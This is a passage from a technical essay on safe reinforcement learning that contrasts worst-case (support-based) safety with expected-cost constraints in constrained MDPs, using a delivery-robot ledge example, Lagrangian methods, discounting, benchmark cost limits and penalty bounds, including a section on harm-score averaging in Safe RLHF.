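Wu and colleagues use this to certify safety in two stages. They first search for a polynomial that is negative everywhere outside $X$ and that, once nonnegative, stays nonnegative under every disturbance. The states where it is nonnegative form a robust invariant set. They then use samples of the disturbance to find states from which the system is likely to reach this set. To do so, they fit a second polynomial that is at most zero outside $X$ and that, for every sampled disturbance, grows by a fixed factor at each step until the system reaches the set. Because this polynomial is bounded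 above on $X$, it can keep growing for only some number $K$ of steps.

A sample can't cover every disturbance. But with enough samples, an established theorem on sampled constraints ensures that each step goes as planned with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The chance of lasting safety is then at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^K.$$

The method can go wrong if the sample is unrepresentative, but the probability of that is kept below one in a thousand. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and a polynomial of degree four in two variables, the sample-size formula gives about 1,500 samples. The exponent $K$ counts only the steps needed to reach the invariant set, so the risk compounds only until the system reaches it.

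In one of their examples, the safe area is a disc of radius 1. Each step multiplies the state's distance $r$ from the centre by $|0.5 + (0.4 + r^2)d|$, where the disturbance $d$ lies between −1 and 1 but is nearly always close to 0. The worst disturbance, $d = 1$, makes this factor $0.9 + r^2$, so the largest robust invariant set is the disc with $r^2 \le 0.1$, a tenth of the safe area. Typical disturbances roughly halve the distance, however, so the system tends to reach this small disc from much further out. The method certified 87% of the safe area. It guarantees lasting safety with a probability of 97% where one step is enough to reach the small disc, and 63% where the system may need fifteen. An earlier method for finite horizons certified nearly the whole safe area, but its guarantee shrinks with every further step and is below 5% after 100.

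On nine test systems, the computed robust invariant sets covered between 6.5% and 67% of the safe set. The regions where lasting safety was guaranteed with at least 80% probability were larger in every case, covering between 19% and 98%. These figures depend on having the right $D$. A disturbance outside $D$ could push the system out of the invariant set, and if such disturbances kept coming, the risk would compound again.

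### Risks that do not add up to certain failure

The risk compounds only if the robot faces it repeatedly. A robot that crosses from Ledge once and then stays in the corridor faces it a single time, so its chance of never falling is 99.9%. That is good enough for many purposes, but support-based safety rules out the crossing.

A risk can also disappear once the system has survived it. Suppose one ledge in a thousand is rotten and gives way under the first robot to cross it, and the rest are sound. The first crossing is as dangerous as before, but a robot that survives it can then cross safely any number of times. An MDP would record in the state whether the ledge has held, and "cross" would be an allowed action after one success. Multiplying 0.999 by itself for each crossing would give the wrong answer because the crossings are not independent.

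A controller can even go on taking risks forever, provided that they shrink fast enough. Let the robot take the short way on its $t$-th visit to Depot with probability $2^{-t}$. Its total risk of ever falling is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 0.001 = 0.001.$$

This policy violates the support-based requirement at every visit, yet it is about as safe as a single crossing. The robot has to count its visits to follow the policy. If it instead took the short way with the same probability at every visit, it would eventually fall, even if that probability were one in a million.

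More generally, let $p_t$ be the risk at visit $t$ for a robot that has survived so far, with every $p_t$ below one. The chance of surviving forever is the product of $1 - p_t$ over all visits. It is positive if the risks have a finite sum and zero if they do not. If the risk is $1/t$ instead of $2^{-t}$, the sum is infinite and the robot falls with probability one. A fall would become more likely than not only after around $10^{300}$ visits, so a fall that is certain in the long run can still come later than any machine will operate.

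Shrinking risks also show why the theorems need a finite model or a compact safe set. Suppose a system has safe states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state $i$ it fails with probability $2^{-i}$ and otherwise moves to state $i+1$. Every state carries some risk, so the removal rule removes them all in its first round. Yet a system that starts in state 1 has a 29% chance of surviving forever, because it keeps moving to states with smaller risks. This can't happen in a finite model, because the system must return to some states again and again, and their risks stay the same.

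The last exception is the most common in practice, because robots run for a limited time. Over a fixed number of steps, the total risk is at most the number of steps times the largest risk at any one step. Ten crossings of the ledge carry a risk of just under 1%. With the rail in place, a robot that crosses ten times a day for ten years makes 36,500 crossings and has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of falling. Discounting also gives later failures less weight.

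Someone responsible for a whole fleet has to count the steps of all its robots, so the horizon is much longer than for a single robot. If the owner runs 10,000 such robots, the fleet makes 365 million crossings in ten years, and the chance that at least one robot falls is about 31%.

The difference between a long time and forever also matters for Tsiokos's criterion that an agent must have a nonempty kernel. The criterion makes sense over an unlimited future, since an empty kernel in a finite model makes failure certain. But an animal that runs some small risk of death every day, whatever it does, also has an empty kernel. Read strictly, the criterion therefore excludes this animal and everything else mortal, even though the animal may live for decades.

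### Where a surviving system ends up

In 1997, de Alfaro proved a theorem about the long-run behavior of any finite MDP. *Revelations* (2024) states it in terms of *end components*. An end component is a set of states, with some actions for each, such that those actions never lead outside the set and can take the system from any state in it to any other. Under every policy, with probability one, the states that a run visits infinitely often and the actions it takes infinitely often in them form an end component.

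A small risk compounds when it is repeated. If a run takes an action infinitely often, then with probability one each possible successor of that action eventually occurs. *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* proves this with an estimate like the one for the empty kernel, dividing the visits into blocks and multiplying the probabilities that the successor fails to occur in each block.

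If a run never enters an unsafe state, the end component contains only safe states, so it is part of the kernel and its actions are allowed. All other actions occur only finitely often. So with probability one, a run that survives forever takes only allowed actions from some step on. The robot with the $2^{-t}$ policy is an example. It has some chance of taking the ledge at every visit, but it does so only finitely many times, and after the last crossing it stays in the corridor and the depot.

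The rule that a move is safe only if every possible successor stays safe holds at every step for a controller that must avoid violations with probability one. A controller that needs only a positive chance of staying safe forever may break the rule at first, but it must be able to reach a state from which it can always follow it.

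## What a limit on expected cost permits

A robot that takes the ledge on every trip will eventually fall, but it can still meet a limit on expected cost. The number of crossings a limit permits depends on what the average covers. The usual methods for solving constrained MDPs find policies whose expected cost is at or near the limit.

### Solving a constrained MDP by counting visits

Because the constraint concerns an average, an engineer can check it without following individual runs. It is enough to know how often the policy takes each action in each state. The *occupancy measure* of a policy $\pi$ records this, with later visits discounted:

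$$y(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The expected discounted cost is the sum of each entry $y(s,a)$ times the cost $c(s,a)$, so the constraint becomes $\sum_{s,a} y(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d$. The expected reward is the same sum with rewards in place of costs.

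A table of nonnegative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when the visits balance. If $\mu(s')$ is the probability that the run starts in $s'$, then for every state $s'$

$$\sum_{a} y(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, y(s,a).$$

The left side counts visits to $s'$, and the right side counts starts and arrivals there. Maximising the reward under these equations and the cost limit is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. The resulting policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $y(s,a) / \sum_{a'} y(s,a')$. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gives the version for a fixed number of steps, which has a separate set of variables for each step.

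For the delivery robot, let the discount factor be 0.99 and let each crossing cost 0.001, the expected number of falls it causes. Write $a$ for the discounted number of times the robot leaves Depot by the short way and $b$ for the long way. The balance equations reduce to

$$0.02088\,a + 0.0199\,b = 1,$$

the reward is $2a + b$, and the cost is $0.00099\,a$. With a limit of 0.02, the best solution is $a = 20.2$ and $b = 29.1$, so the robot takes the short way with probability $20.2/49.3$, or 41%, on every visit to Depot. It earns 69.5, compared with 50.3 for always taking the corridor and 95.8 for always taking the ledge. It also falls eventually with probability one.

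The coin toss at Depot brings the expected cost up to the limit. Always taking the corridor would incur no cost, and always taking the ledge would exceed the limit. With a single cost limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. In an example from Simão and colleagues, the agent has a probability $p$ of landing in a state where only a costly action earns a reward. If the limit is $c$, the best policy takes that action with probability $c/p$. With $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, an agent that reaches this state takes the costly action one time in five and then incurs its full cost.

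### The Lagrangian method

A linear program needs the transition probabilities and a variable for every state and action. A robot that steers by camera has far too many states for that, and nobody knows its probabilities. Deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network, mostly uses the Lagrangian method instead. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected total cost. The method looks for a solution of

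$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[\, J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\,\big].$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of cost. If a policy exceeds the limit, the minimum over $\lambda$ is minus infinity, because raising $\lambda$ lowers the bracket without bound. If the policy meets the limit, the minimum is its ordinary reward, attained at $\lambda = 0$. The outer maximum is therefore reached by the policy with the highest reward within the limit.

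In practice, as Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first adjusts the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. It then estimates the average cost $\hat{J}_c$ from recent episodes and updates the price with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\big).$$

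If the average cost of recent episodes is 40, the limit is 25 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.01, the Lagrange multiplier rises by 0.15. It falls again when the average drops below 25.

A designer could also fix a penalty for each unit of cost and never change it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) objects that there is no way to check before training which penalty matches a desired level of safety. The delivery robot's best policy is always to take the ledge if the penalty is below 960 per fall, and never to take it if the penalty is above 960. A designer who tries 900 and then 1,000 will therefore not see a policy that takes the ledge only some of the time. The multiplier update at least moves the penalty towards 960 automatically.

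A Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty on costs in response to those the agent has already incurred. Chow and colleagues point out that a Lagrangian policy is safe only in the limit of long training, with little assurance about the policies used along the way. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) apply this update during deployment. Their agent keeps its network fixed and raises the penalty after each episode that went over budget, which makes it more cautious in the next one. In tests on five simulated environments, this lowered the average cost in all of them and the average final reward in four. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee that the agent stays within the budget.

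### Why researchers like the formulation

The occupancy measures of an MDP form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of two of them is also the occupancy measure of some policy. Since reward and cost are linear in $y$, any local optimum is also a global optimum. Convexity also justifies the Lagrangian method, provided that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) use this margin to bound the Lagrange multipliers in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*. If some policy keeps every expected cost at least $\xi$ below its limit, and an episode has $H$ steps with rewards of at most 1, the optimal multipliers sum to at most $H/\xi$. A limit of zero leaves no margin, since costs cannot be negative.

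Memory gives the controller no advantage when costs are discounted. For any policy that depends on the whole history, the memoryless policy computed from its occupancy measure has that same measure, and therefore the same expected reward and cost. Chow and colleagues cite a theorem from Altman's book that gives the same result for undiscounted problems that end within a bounded time.

With a fixed horizon or a discount, expected cost also changes smoothly with the probabilities, so small errors in an engineer's estimates of them cause only small errors in the result. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a fatal fall in the corridor empties the viability kernel, but it raises the expected discounted number of falls on that route only from zero to about $5 \times 10^{-11}$. Without a horizon or a discount, the same chance raises the expected number of falls from zero to one.

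Finally, the multiplier gives the rate at which tightening the limit reduces reward, a figure the support-based rule does not provide. For the robot with a limit of 0.02, the rate is 960 units of reward per fall, so relaxing the limit by 0.001 would increase reward by about 0.96. An owner who loses more than 960 units when a robot falls has set the limit too high.

### Fifty-one crossings in a hundred trips

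Suppose the owner drops the discount and allows at most 0.05 expected falls over 100 trips. The expected number of falls after $N$ crossings is $1 - 0.999^N$. This is 0.0497 for 51 crossings and 0.0507 for 52, so the robot may take the ledge on 51 of the 100 trips. The linear program's solution earns slightly more by adding a 52nd crossing with probability 0.27. It also puts all the crossings last, because a robot that falls near the end misses fewer paid trips.

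The limit applies to cost averaged over possible outcomes, so the policy meets it even though the robot falls and is lost in about 5% of runs. If a thousand robots follow the policy, about fifty fall without violating the limit. If the owner grants a new allowance after every hundred trips, the chance that a given robot has fallen reaches 64% after 2,000 trips.

An average also does not show how the harm is spread. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that expected cost treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. A limit of an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, for example, allows 25 in every episode, but it also allows 1,000 in one episode out of forty and none in the rest. They propose measuring the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps as well. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety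 Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that a policy can meet its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. It proposes a filter that compares each action's cost with a threshold derived from the remaining budget and time.

### Discounting away a certain fall

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a robot that always takes the ledge makes its first crossing at step 1, its second at step 3, and so on. It is still standing before crossing $k+1$ with probability $0.999^k$. Its expected discounted number of falls is therefore

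$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 0.99^{2k+1} \cdot 0.999^k \cdot 0.001 = \frac{0.00099}{1 - 0.99^2 \cdot 0.999} \approx 0.047.$$

A limit of 0.05 does not restrict this robot. It may take the ledge on every trip for as long as it lasts, although it is then certain to fall.

The number 0.047 is the probability that the robot falls before it shuts down, if it has a 1% chance of shutting down for good after every step, whatever it is doing. The robot is then still running at step $t$ with probability $0.99^t$, which is the weight that discounting gives to that step. The expected discounted cost therefore equals the expected undiscounted cost up to the random shutdown. On average, the shutdown comes after 100 steps, or about 50 trips.

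If robots really retire at random after about 50 trips, the owner can rely on the figure. Otherwise, the discount factor has changed the safety requirement. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 gives the same policy on the same ledge an expected discounted cost of 0.33. Engineers often choose the discount factor to keep learning stable, yet this choice can determine whether a dangerous policy counts as safe. For this reason, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, who have autonomous driving in mind, insist in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the probability of failure must not be discounted, even if the reward is.

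A discounted budget is also hard to compare with an undiscounted one. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a budget $d$ into a limit of $d(1-\gamma)$ per step. For a budget of 25 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 0.25 per step. A policy that averages this cost per step accumulates 250 over an episode of 1,000 steps, ten times the nominal budget.

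### Mixing a safe policy with a dangerous one

If an episode now consists of 1,000 trips, a robot that always takes the ledge has a 63% chance of falling during the episode, and one that always takes the corridor has no chance of falling. Suppose the owner chooses between these policies at random at the start of each episode, picking the ledge with probability 0.079. The expected number of falls per episode is then 0.05, which meets the limit, but in about one episode in thirteen the robot follows a policy that will probably destroy it.

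Under the linear program's constraint, this lottery is as acceptable as any other policy with the same average cost, but it would be less acceptable to someone who has to work next to the robot during a bad episode.

Training can produce such a mixture unintentionally. The delivery robot's best policy switches from always taking the ledge to never taking it when the Lagrange multiplier rises past 960, so a Lagrangian algorithm that keeps adjusting the multiplier around that value may alternate between the two policies. If it spends half of its training on each, the average expected discounted cost is 0.024, which meets a limit of 0.03. But if training stops during a ledge phase, the deployed policy has an expected discounted cost of 0.047, which is over the limit.

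Tran and colleagues stress that engineers deploy a single policy rather than an average of all the policies from training. They damp the swings by adding terms that favour randomised policies and small multipliers, and prove that the final policy then comes close to meeting the limit. In the basic setting with finitely many states, they reduce the bound on the number of episodes needed for an error of $\epsilon$ from the order of $\epsilon^{-14}$ to $\epsilon^{-6}$. Under the new bound, halving the error takes about 64 times as many episodes, compared with about 16,000 times as many under the earlier one.

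Lee and colleagues found that requiring a policy without randomness can also cause endless switching. In their example, the agent's probability of failure must not exceed 0.85. Going left every time fails with probability 0.89, but going left once and then always right fails with probability 0.82. If an algorithm's current policy is to go right, a single step left stays within the limit, so the algorithm switches to going left. Always going left exceeds the limit, so it switches back, and this repeats forever.

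### Cancelling one violation against another

The costs so far were never negative, so good behaviour could not lower the total. When costs can be negative, good behaviour can offset bad behaviour. This happens in the training of language models. Safe RLHF trains a model on human judgements of its answers, using one learned score for helpfulness and another for harm. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets out, the method maximises the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score under a limit.

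Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the resulting problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their setting, an answer is safe if its harm score is at most zero. Suppose a model scores −10 on one prompt and +5 on another. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although half of its answers are unsafe. Lowering the first score further would allow an even more harmful answer to the second prompt.

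Peng and colleagues also measured this effect in a small Llama model. After Safe RLHF training, its average harm score was −6.92, well below the limit, but only 77% of its answers were individually within it. They then replaced each score $C$ in the constraint with $\max(C, 0)$, so that safe answers count as zero and cannot offset unsafe ones. The share of safe answers rose to 91%. When GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts, the share rose from 46% to 69%, which left nearly a third judged unsafe.

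Other researchers change the constraint itself. One successor to Safe RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and another constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of its average.

Even with nonnegative costs, cancellation can occur across training episodes. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy in episode $k$. A researcher can total the violations over $K$ episodes in either of these ways:

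$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

If the limit is 25 and the expected cost alternates between 0 and 50, the first total returns to zero after every pair of episodes, while the second grows by 25. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) observed in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that known guarantees for Lagrangian methods over a fixed number of steps allowed this kind of offsetting. They gave an algorithm for which the second total grows only like $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average excess per episode shrinks roughly tenfold when training lasts a hundred times as long.

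*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) goes further by keeping the expected cost under the limit in every training episode, with high probability. The algorithm draws many candidate models of the unknown dynamics and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened limit in all of them. It needs a starting model good enough to certify at least one policy as safe. In a test on a remote-controlled race car, where the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, a practical version stayed within the limit throughout, while a version that checked only the average prediction incurred higher costs. The guarantee prevents offsetting between episodes but still allows averaging within an episode, because it limits an expected total. Vignola and colleagues name safety in every state as future work.

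### What a benchmark limit of 25 means

Most published comparisons of safe learning algorithms use a positive cost limit, usually 25. This number comes from experiments on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues introduced in 2019. A robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile objects and moving obstacles. It incurs a cost of 1 for every step with an unsafe interaction. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a robot that just meets the limit spends 2.5% of its time in interactions that the designers labelled unsafe.

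The paper opens with the demand that robots "should never cause injury" to people while they explore. A limit of 25 does not express that demand. But the simulated costs mostly stand for entering a hazardous situation rather than an injury, and Ray and colleagues argue that engineers prevent harm by avoiding hazards.

Even this limit was hard to meet. On average across the 18 tasks with constraints, a Lagrangian version of the PPO algorithm removed 97% of ordinary PPO's excess cost but kept only 24% of its reward. Constrained Policy Optimization, which was designed to respect the limit at every update, removed 41% of the excess cost and kept 78% of the reward.

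*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a much faster benchmark with eight task families and three levels of difficulty, also sets the limit at 25. It calls a trained policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below that limit. A safe policy can therefore incur almost 3,200 units of cost in total, distributed in any way across the episodes. In some tasks, a unit is one step above a speed limit or outside a permitted region, while in others the cost grows with the robot's height above a limit. The formal constraint discounts the cost, but the reported figures are undiscounted.

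An algorithm wins a CRAX task if it earns the highest reward among those with a cost below 25. An algorithm with an average cost of 24.9 beats one with an average cost of zero if it earns slightly more reward, so the ranking gives researchers no reason to reduce violations further once the cost is below 25. Ray and colleagues had proposed a stricter comparison, in which one training run beats another only if it is at least as good on both reward and the rate of unsafe steps during training, and better on at least one.

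When costs are nonnegative, a limit on the average cost also limits the share of episodes with very high costs. If the average is at most 25, then at most 10% of episodes can cost 250 or more, and at most 2.5% can cost 1,000 or more. But every episode could still contain a violation.

### When an average is the right measure

Tomilin and colleagues chose the expected-cost constraint because it is the most widely adopted. Wide adoption makes results comparable, but it is little evidence that the constraint suits a given danger, and there are better arguments for using it.

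A limit on expected cost suits harm that is frequent, small and additive. Suppose that on each trip the robot has a 2% chance of scuffing a parcel, and that each scuff costs the owner 3 euros. Over a year of 100,000 independent trips, the owner can expect 2,000 scuffs, with a standard deviation of about 44, so the bill will almost certainly be within a few hundred euros of the expected 6,000. A guarantee for every possible run would have to allow for 100,000 scuffed parcels, which in practice will never happen. Delays and lost packets in a communication network are harms of the same kind. Ray and colleagues argue that equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, though they concede that an average does not show whether behaviour is steady or swings wildly.

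In other cases, nobody can reduce the risk to zero. When the viability kernel is empty, the support-based rule rejects every policy, but an expected cost over a fixed period can still rank them. Peng and colleagues consider it extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to find a language model whose every answer is safe. This is plausible because, in the usual way of generating text, the model gives at least a tiny probability to every word in its vocabulary, and hence to every harmful sentence. Similarly, Ray and colleagues note that an agent that learns by trial and error, without a model of its surroundings, has to experience unsafe events to learn about them.

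Keeping cost separate from reward is also useful, whatever form the limit takes, because a cost function learned for one job may carry over to another. For example, a rule against striking people applies whether a robot assembles furniture or delivers parcels.

None of these arguments justifies using an average for the fall itself. A robot lost in a fall cannot make up for it on later trips, and its owner may have no other robot. If the kernel is empty, the owner must accept some risk, but can at least state it as the undiscounted probability that the robot will fall during its working life under the one policy it will run.

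## When the two kinds of constraint agree

Lowering the limit on expected cost makes the delivery robot take the ledge less often. But with a discount factor of 0.99, even a limit of one in a million lets it take the ledge on about one in 50,000 visits to Depot, and a robot that does so still eventually falls with probability one. Only a limit of exactly zero keeps it off the ledge, and at that limit the expected-cost constraint and support-based safety are the same requirement.

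### A limit of zero

Let $C$ be the total cost of a run, with or without discounting, and suppose that no single cost is negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] = 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Pr\nolimits_\pi(C = 0) = 1.$$

If the cost $C$ is zero with probability one, its average is zero. Suppose instead that $C$ is positive with positive probability. Every positive number exceeds $1/k$ for some whole number $k$, so $C > 1/k$ has positive probability for at least one $k$. The average is then at least $\tfrac{1}{k}\Pr_\pi(C > 1/k)$, which is positive.

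Suppose a finite MDP assigns a cost of at least $c$ to every unsafe step and no cost to any other step. If a history with probability $q$ enters an unsafe state at step $t$, the expected cost is at least $\gamma^t q c$. All three factors are positive, so a limit of zero on expected cost rules out every violating history, and the policy is safe on every possible run.

When the limit is zero, the weight given to a fall and the discount factor have no effect, although both matter a great deal at positive limits. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the weight of a fall at step 1,000 to about 0.00004 of its original value, which is still more than zero. The choice of starting states also matters less. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) objects that a constrained MDP limits only an average over starting states,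 although safety should hold from each of them. This objection is right when the limit is positive, but an average of nonnegative numbers is zero only if each of them is zero, so a single constraint with a limit of zero already covers every starting state that has positive probability.

The agreement depends on having no negative costs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a limit of zero on average total cost, but uses negative costs to keep the chance of any violation in an episode at or below a threshold $\delta$. For an episode of 1,000 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, each unsafe step has a cost of 0.99999 and each safe step has a cost of −0.00001. The total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus 0.01, so the constraint allows an average of up to 0.01 unsafe steps per episode. This keeps the chance of any violation at or below 1%, but it is stricter than the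 threshold. A policy with a 0.2% chance of a violation that lasts ten steps meets the threshold but averages 0.02 unsafe steps, so it fails the constraint.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that researchers should use a zero limit wherever a violation means a wrecked robot or a car accident. It objects that positive limits turn part of the problem statement into a tuning parameter, since the number of violations an algorithm needs to learn varies greatly between tasks. A zero limit also makes the problem simpler in principle. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that, for deterministic systems, a zero limit leaves an ordinary, unconstrained MDP inside the viability kernel. The best policy can then be deterministic and doesn't depend on where the run starts.

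### A multiplier that can only rise

Lagrangian training needs a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, a requirement called Slater's condition. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) relies on this condition to swap the maximisation over policies and the minimisation over multipliers without changing the answer, and to put a finite bound on the best multiplier. The bound in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), like that of Tran and colleagues, is inversely proportional to the margin between the policy's expected cost and the limit. When the limit is zero, there is no margin and the bound is no longer finite.

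For the delivery robot, this does no harm on paper. Any multiplier above 960 makes the corridor the best route, so the best multipliers form a range with no upper end, and an exact calculation can stop at any of them. During training, though, the usual update becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,\hat{J}_c,$$

and since the estimated cost $\hat{J}_c$ is never negative, the multiplier can never fall. Suppose an untrained agent averages a cost of 40 over its first 100 updates, with a step size of 0.01. The multiplier reaches 40 and stays at least that high, even if a value of 5 would have been enough. It also keeps rising if the policy is a neural network that gives every action some probability, because violations then never stop altogether.

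In some problems, no finite multiplier is large enough to enforce the cost limit. Suppose a robot chooses a speed $u$ between 0 and 1, with reward $u$ and expected cost $u^2$. A cost limit of zero requires it to stand still. But for any $\lambda \ge \tfrac12$, the speed that maximises $u - \lambda u^2$ is $1/(2\lambda)$, which is positive. The robot slows down as the multiplier grows but never stops, so the multiplier keeps growing, roughly as the cube root of the number of updates. A finite MDP avoids this problem because its actions can't have arbitrarily small positive expected costs.

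*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related failure. Its algorithm searches for the next policy only in a neighbourhood of the current one, and if no policy there meets the limit, the multiplier tends to infinity. This is likely to happen when an agent starts out clumsy and has a limit of zero.

A common defence against estimation error is to aim for a stricter limit than the real one. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) does this when learning from recorded data, and shows that no algorithm learning from such data can guarantee staying within the limit unless Slater's condition holds. This defence is unavailable when the limit is zero, because no stricter limit exists.

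One way to fix this is to replace the penalty for violations with a signed distance. Each run is scored by how many metres the robot went past the edge at its worst moment, so a robot whose closest approach was half a metre from the edge scores −0.5. Because that score is negative, the multiplier can fall again. This works for deterministic systems, but when outcomes are random, averaging the scores would let a wide margin in one run offset a fall in another.

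Zhang and colleagues accept signed measures of this sort as well as ordinary costs. They train a network that gives each state its own multiplier, and add a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately while the multiplier is still adjusting. In their experiments, this made training steadier and improved both safety and reward compared with earlier methods. With ordinary nonnegative costs, however, their target for the multiplier still never drops below its previous value. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets a large upper bound on the multiplier instead. Once the multiplier reaches that bound, the method applies a fixed penalty, and its safety depends on whether that penalty is large enough.

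### How large a penalty has to be

In a finite MDP with discounting, a large enough fixed penalty always enforces safety if the starting state is in the kernel. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$ and that the first violation subtracts $P$ from the reward. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its value is at least zero. Since reward minus penalty is a single objective, some fixed rule assigning one action to each state is optimal.

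Suppose such a rule can lead to a violation. The shortest path to the violation visits no state twice, so it has fewer steps than the model has states. Call the number of states $n$ and the probability of the path $q$. Even if the rule earned $r_{\max}$ at every step forever, its value would be at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^n q P,$$

which is negative as soon as

$$P > \frac{r_{\max}}{q\,\gamma^n (1-\gamma)}.$$

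Beyond that point every unsafe policy is worse than a safe one, so the optimal policy is safe. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives this bound, where $q$ is the smallest probability of any $n$-step path.

The delivery robot's model has four states, a best reward of 2, a discount factor of 0.99 and a falling path with probability 0.001. The bound is

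$$\frac{2}{0.001 \times 0.99^4 \times 0.01} \approx 208{,}000.$$

An engineer who doesn't know the paths can replace $q$ with the smallest nonzero transition probability raised to the power $n$, as Miller and colleagues suggest for the worst case. In this example, the replacement value is $10^{-12}$, which gives a penalty of about $2 \times 10^{14}$.

The robot actually switches to the safe policy at a penalty of 960. The bound is much higher because it assumes that the unsafe rule earns the maximum reward at every step, that the safe policy earns nothing, and that there is only one opportunity to fall. Even a tighter bound would have to depend on $q$, because a short trip earns 1 more than a long one and the expected penalty per crossing has to outweigh that gain. With the rail, which cuts the risk to one in a billion, the penalty has to be about a billion. The required penalty grows as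 the risk shrinks, so no single penalty is large enough for every model.

Penalties this large cause rounding errors in a computer. Near one billion, neighbouring values in single precision are 64 apart, so adding a reward of 2 to such a penalty changes nothing. Miller and colleagues mention choosing a number format as one practical use of their formula. A penalty of any size also has no effect until the learner incurs it, and a robot that tries the ledge 100 times has a 90% chance of not falling.

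The penalty also grows with the delay before failure. Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty suffices in deterministic systems if failure follows within a bounded time $T_f$ once it is unavoidable, and their formula for the penalty contains the factor $\gamma^{-T_f}$. This factor is about 150 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T_f = 500$ steps, and almost 38,000 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $T_f = 100$ steps. They therefore recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is inevitable, rather than the crash itself.

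The penalty needed also depends on the reward function. Their simulated satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When it was rewarded only for reaching the right orbit and staying there, any positive penalty was enough. When it was rewarded for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect rewards on its way to a crash.

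In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) study undiscounted tasks that end, and seek the smallest penalty that makes the agent minimise its probability of failure. That goal still makes sense when some risk is unavoidable. Their penalty is the range of the rewards times $D/C$, where $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of the task and $C$ is the smallest difference between two policies in the probability of ending safely. If the choice of one crossing changes that probability by 0.001, then $C$ is at most 0.001, and the penalty again grows as one over the risk. The formula fails if two policies are equally safe, since $C$ is then zero. In a small gridworld with lava, they found that penalties larger than necessary slowed learning.

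These theorems concern the optimal policy, which training may not find. Miller and colleagues applied their penalty to simulated vehicles that switch between an experimental controller and a backup. They tested the network after every round of training and chose the best-performing version that had stayed safe. The chosen networks were safe in the reported scenarios, including some with starting positions not used in training. In most scenarios, they also used the experimental controller more than older switching methods did. Because only safe versions could be chosen, it is hard to tell how much of the safety came from the penalty.

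### Risk measures between the average and the worst case

A penalty changes the costs and keeps the average. A risk measure keeps the costs and replaces the average with something that gives more weight to bad outcomes. The exponential, or entropic, risk measure is

$$\rho_\beta(C) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big].$$

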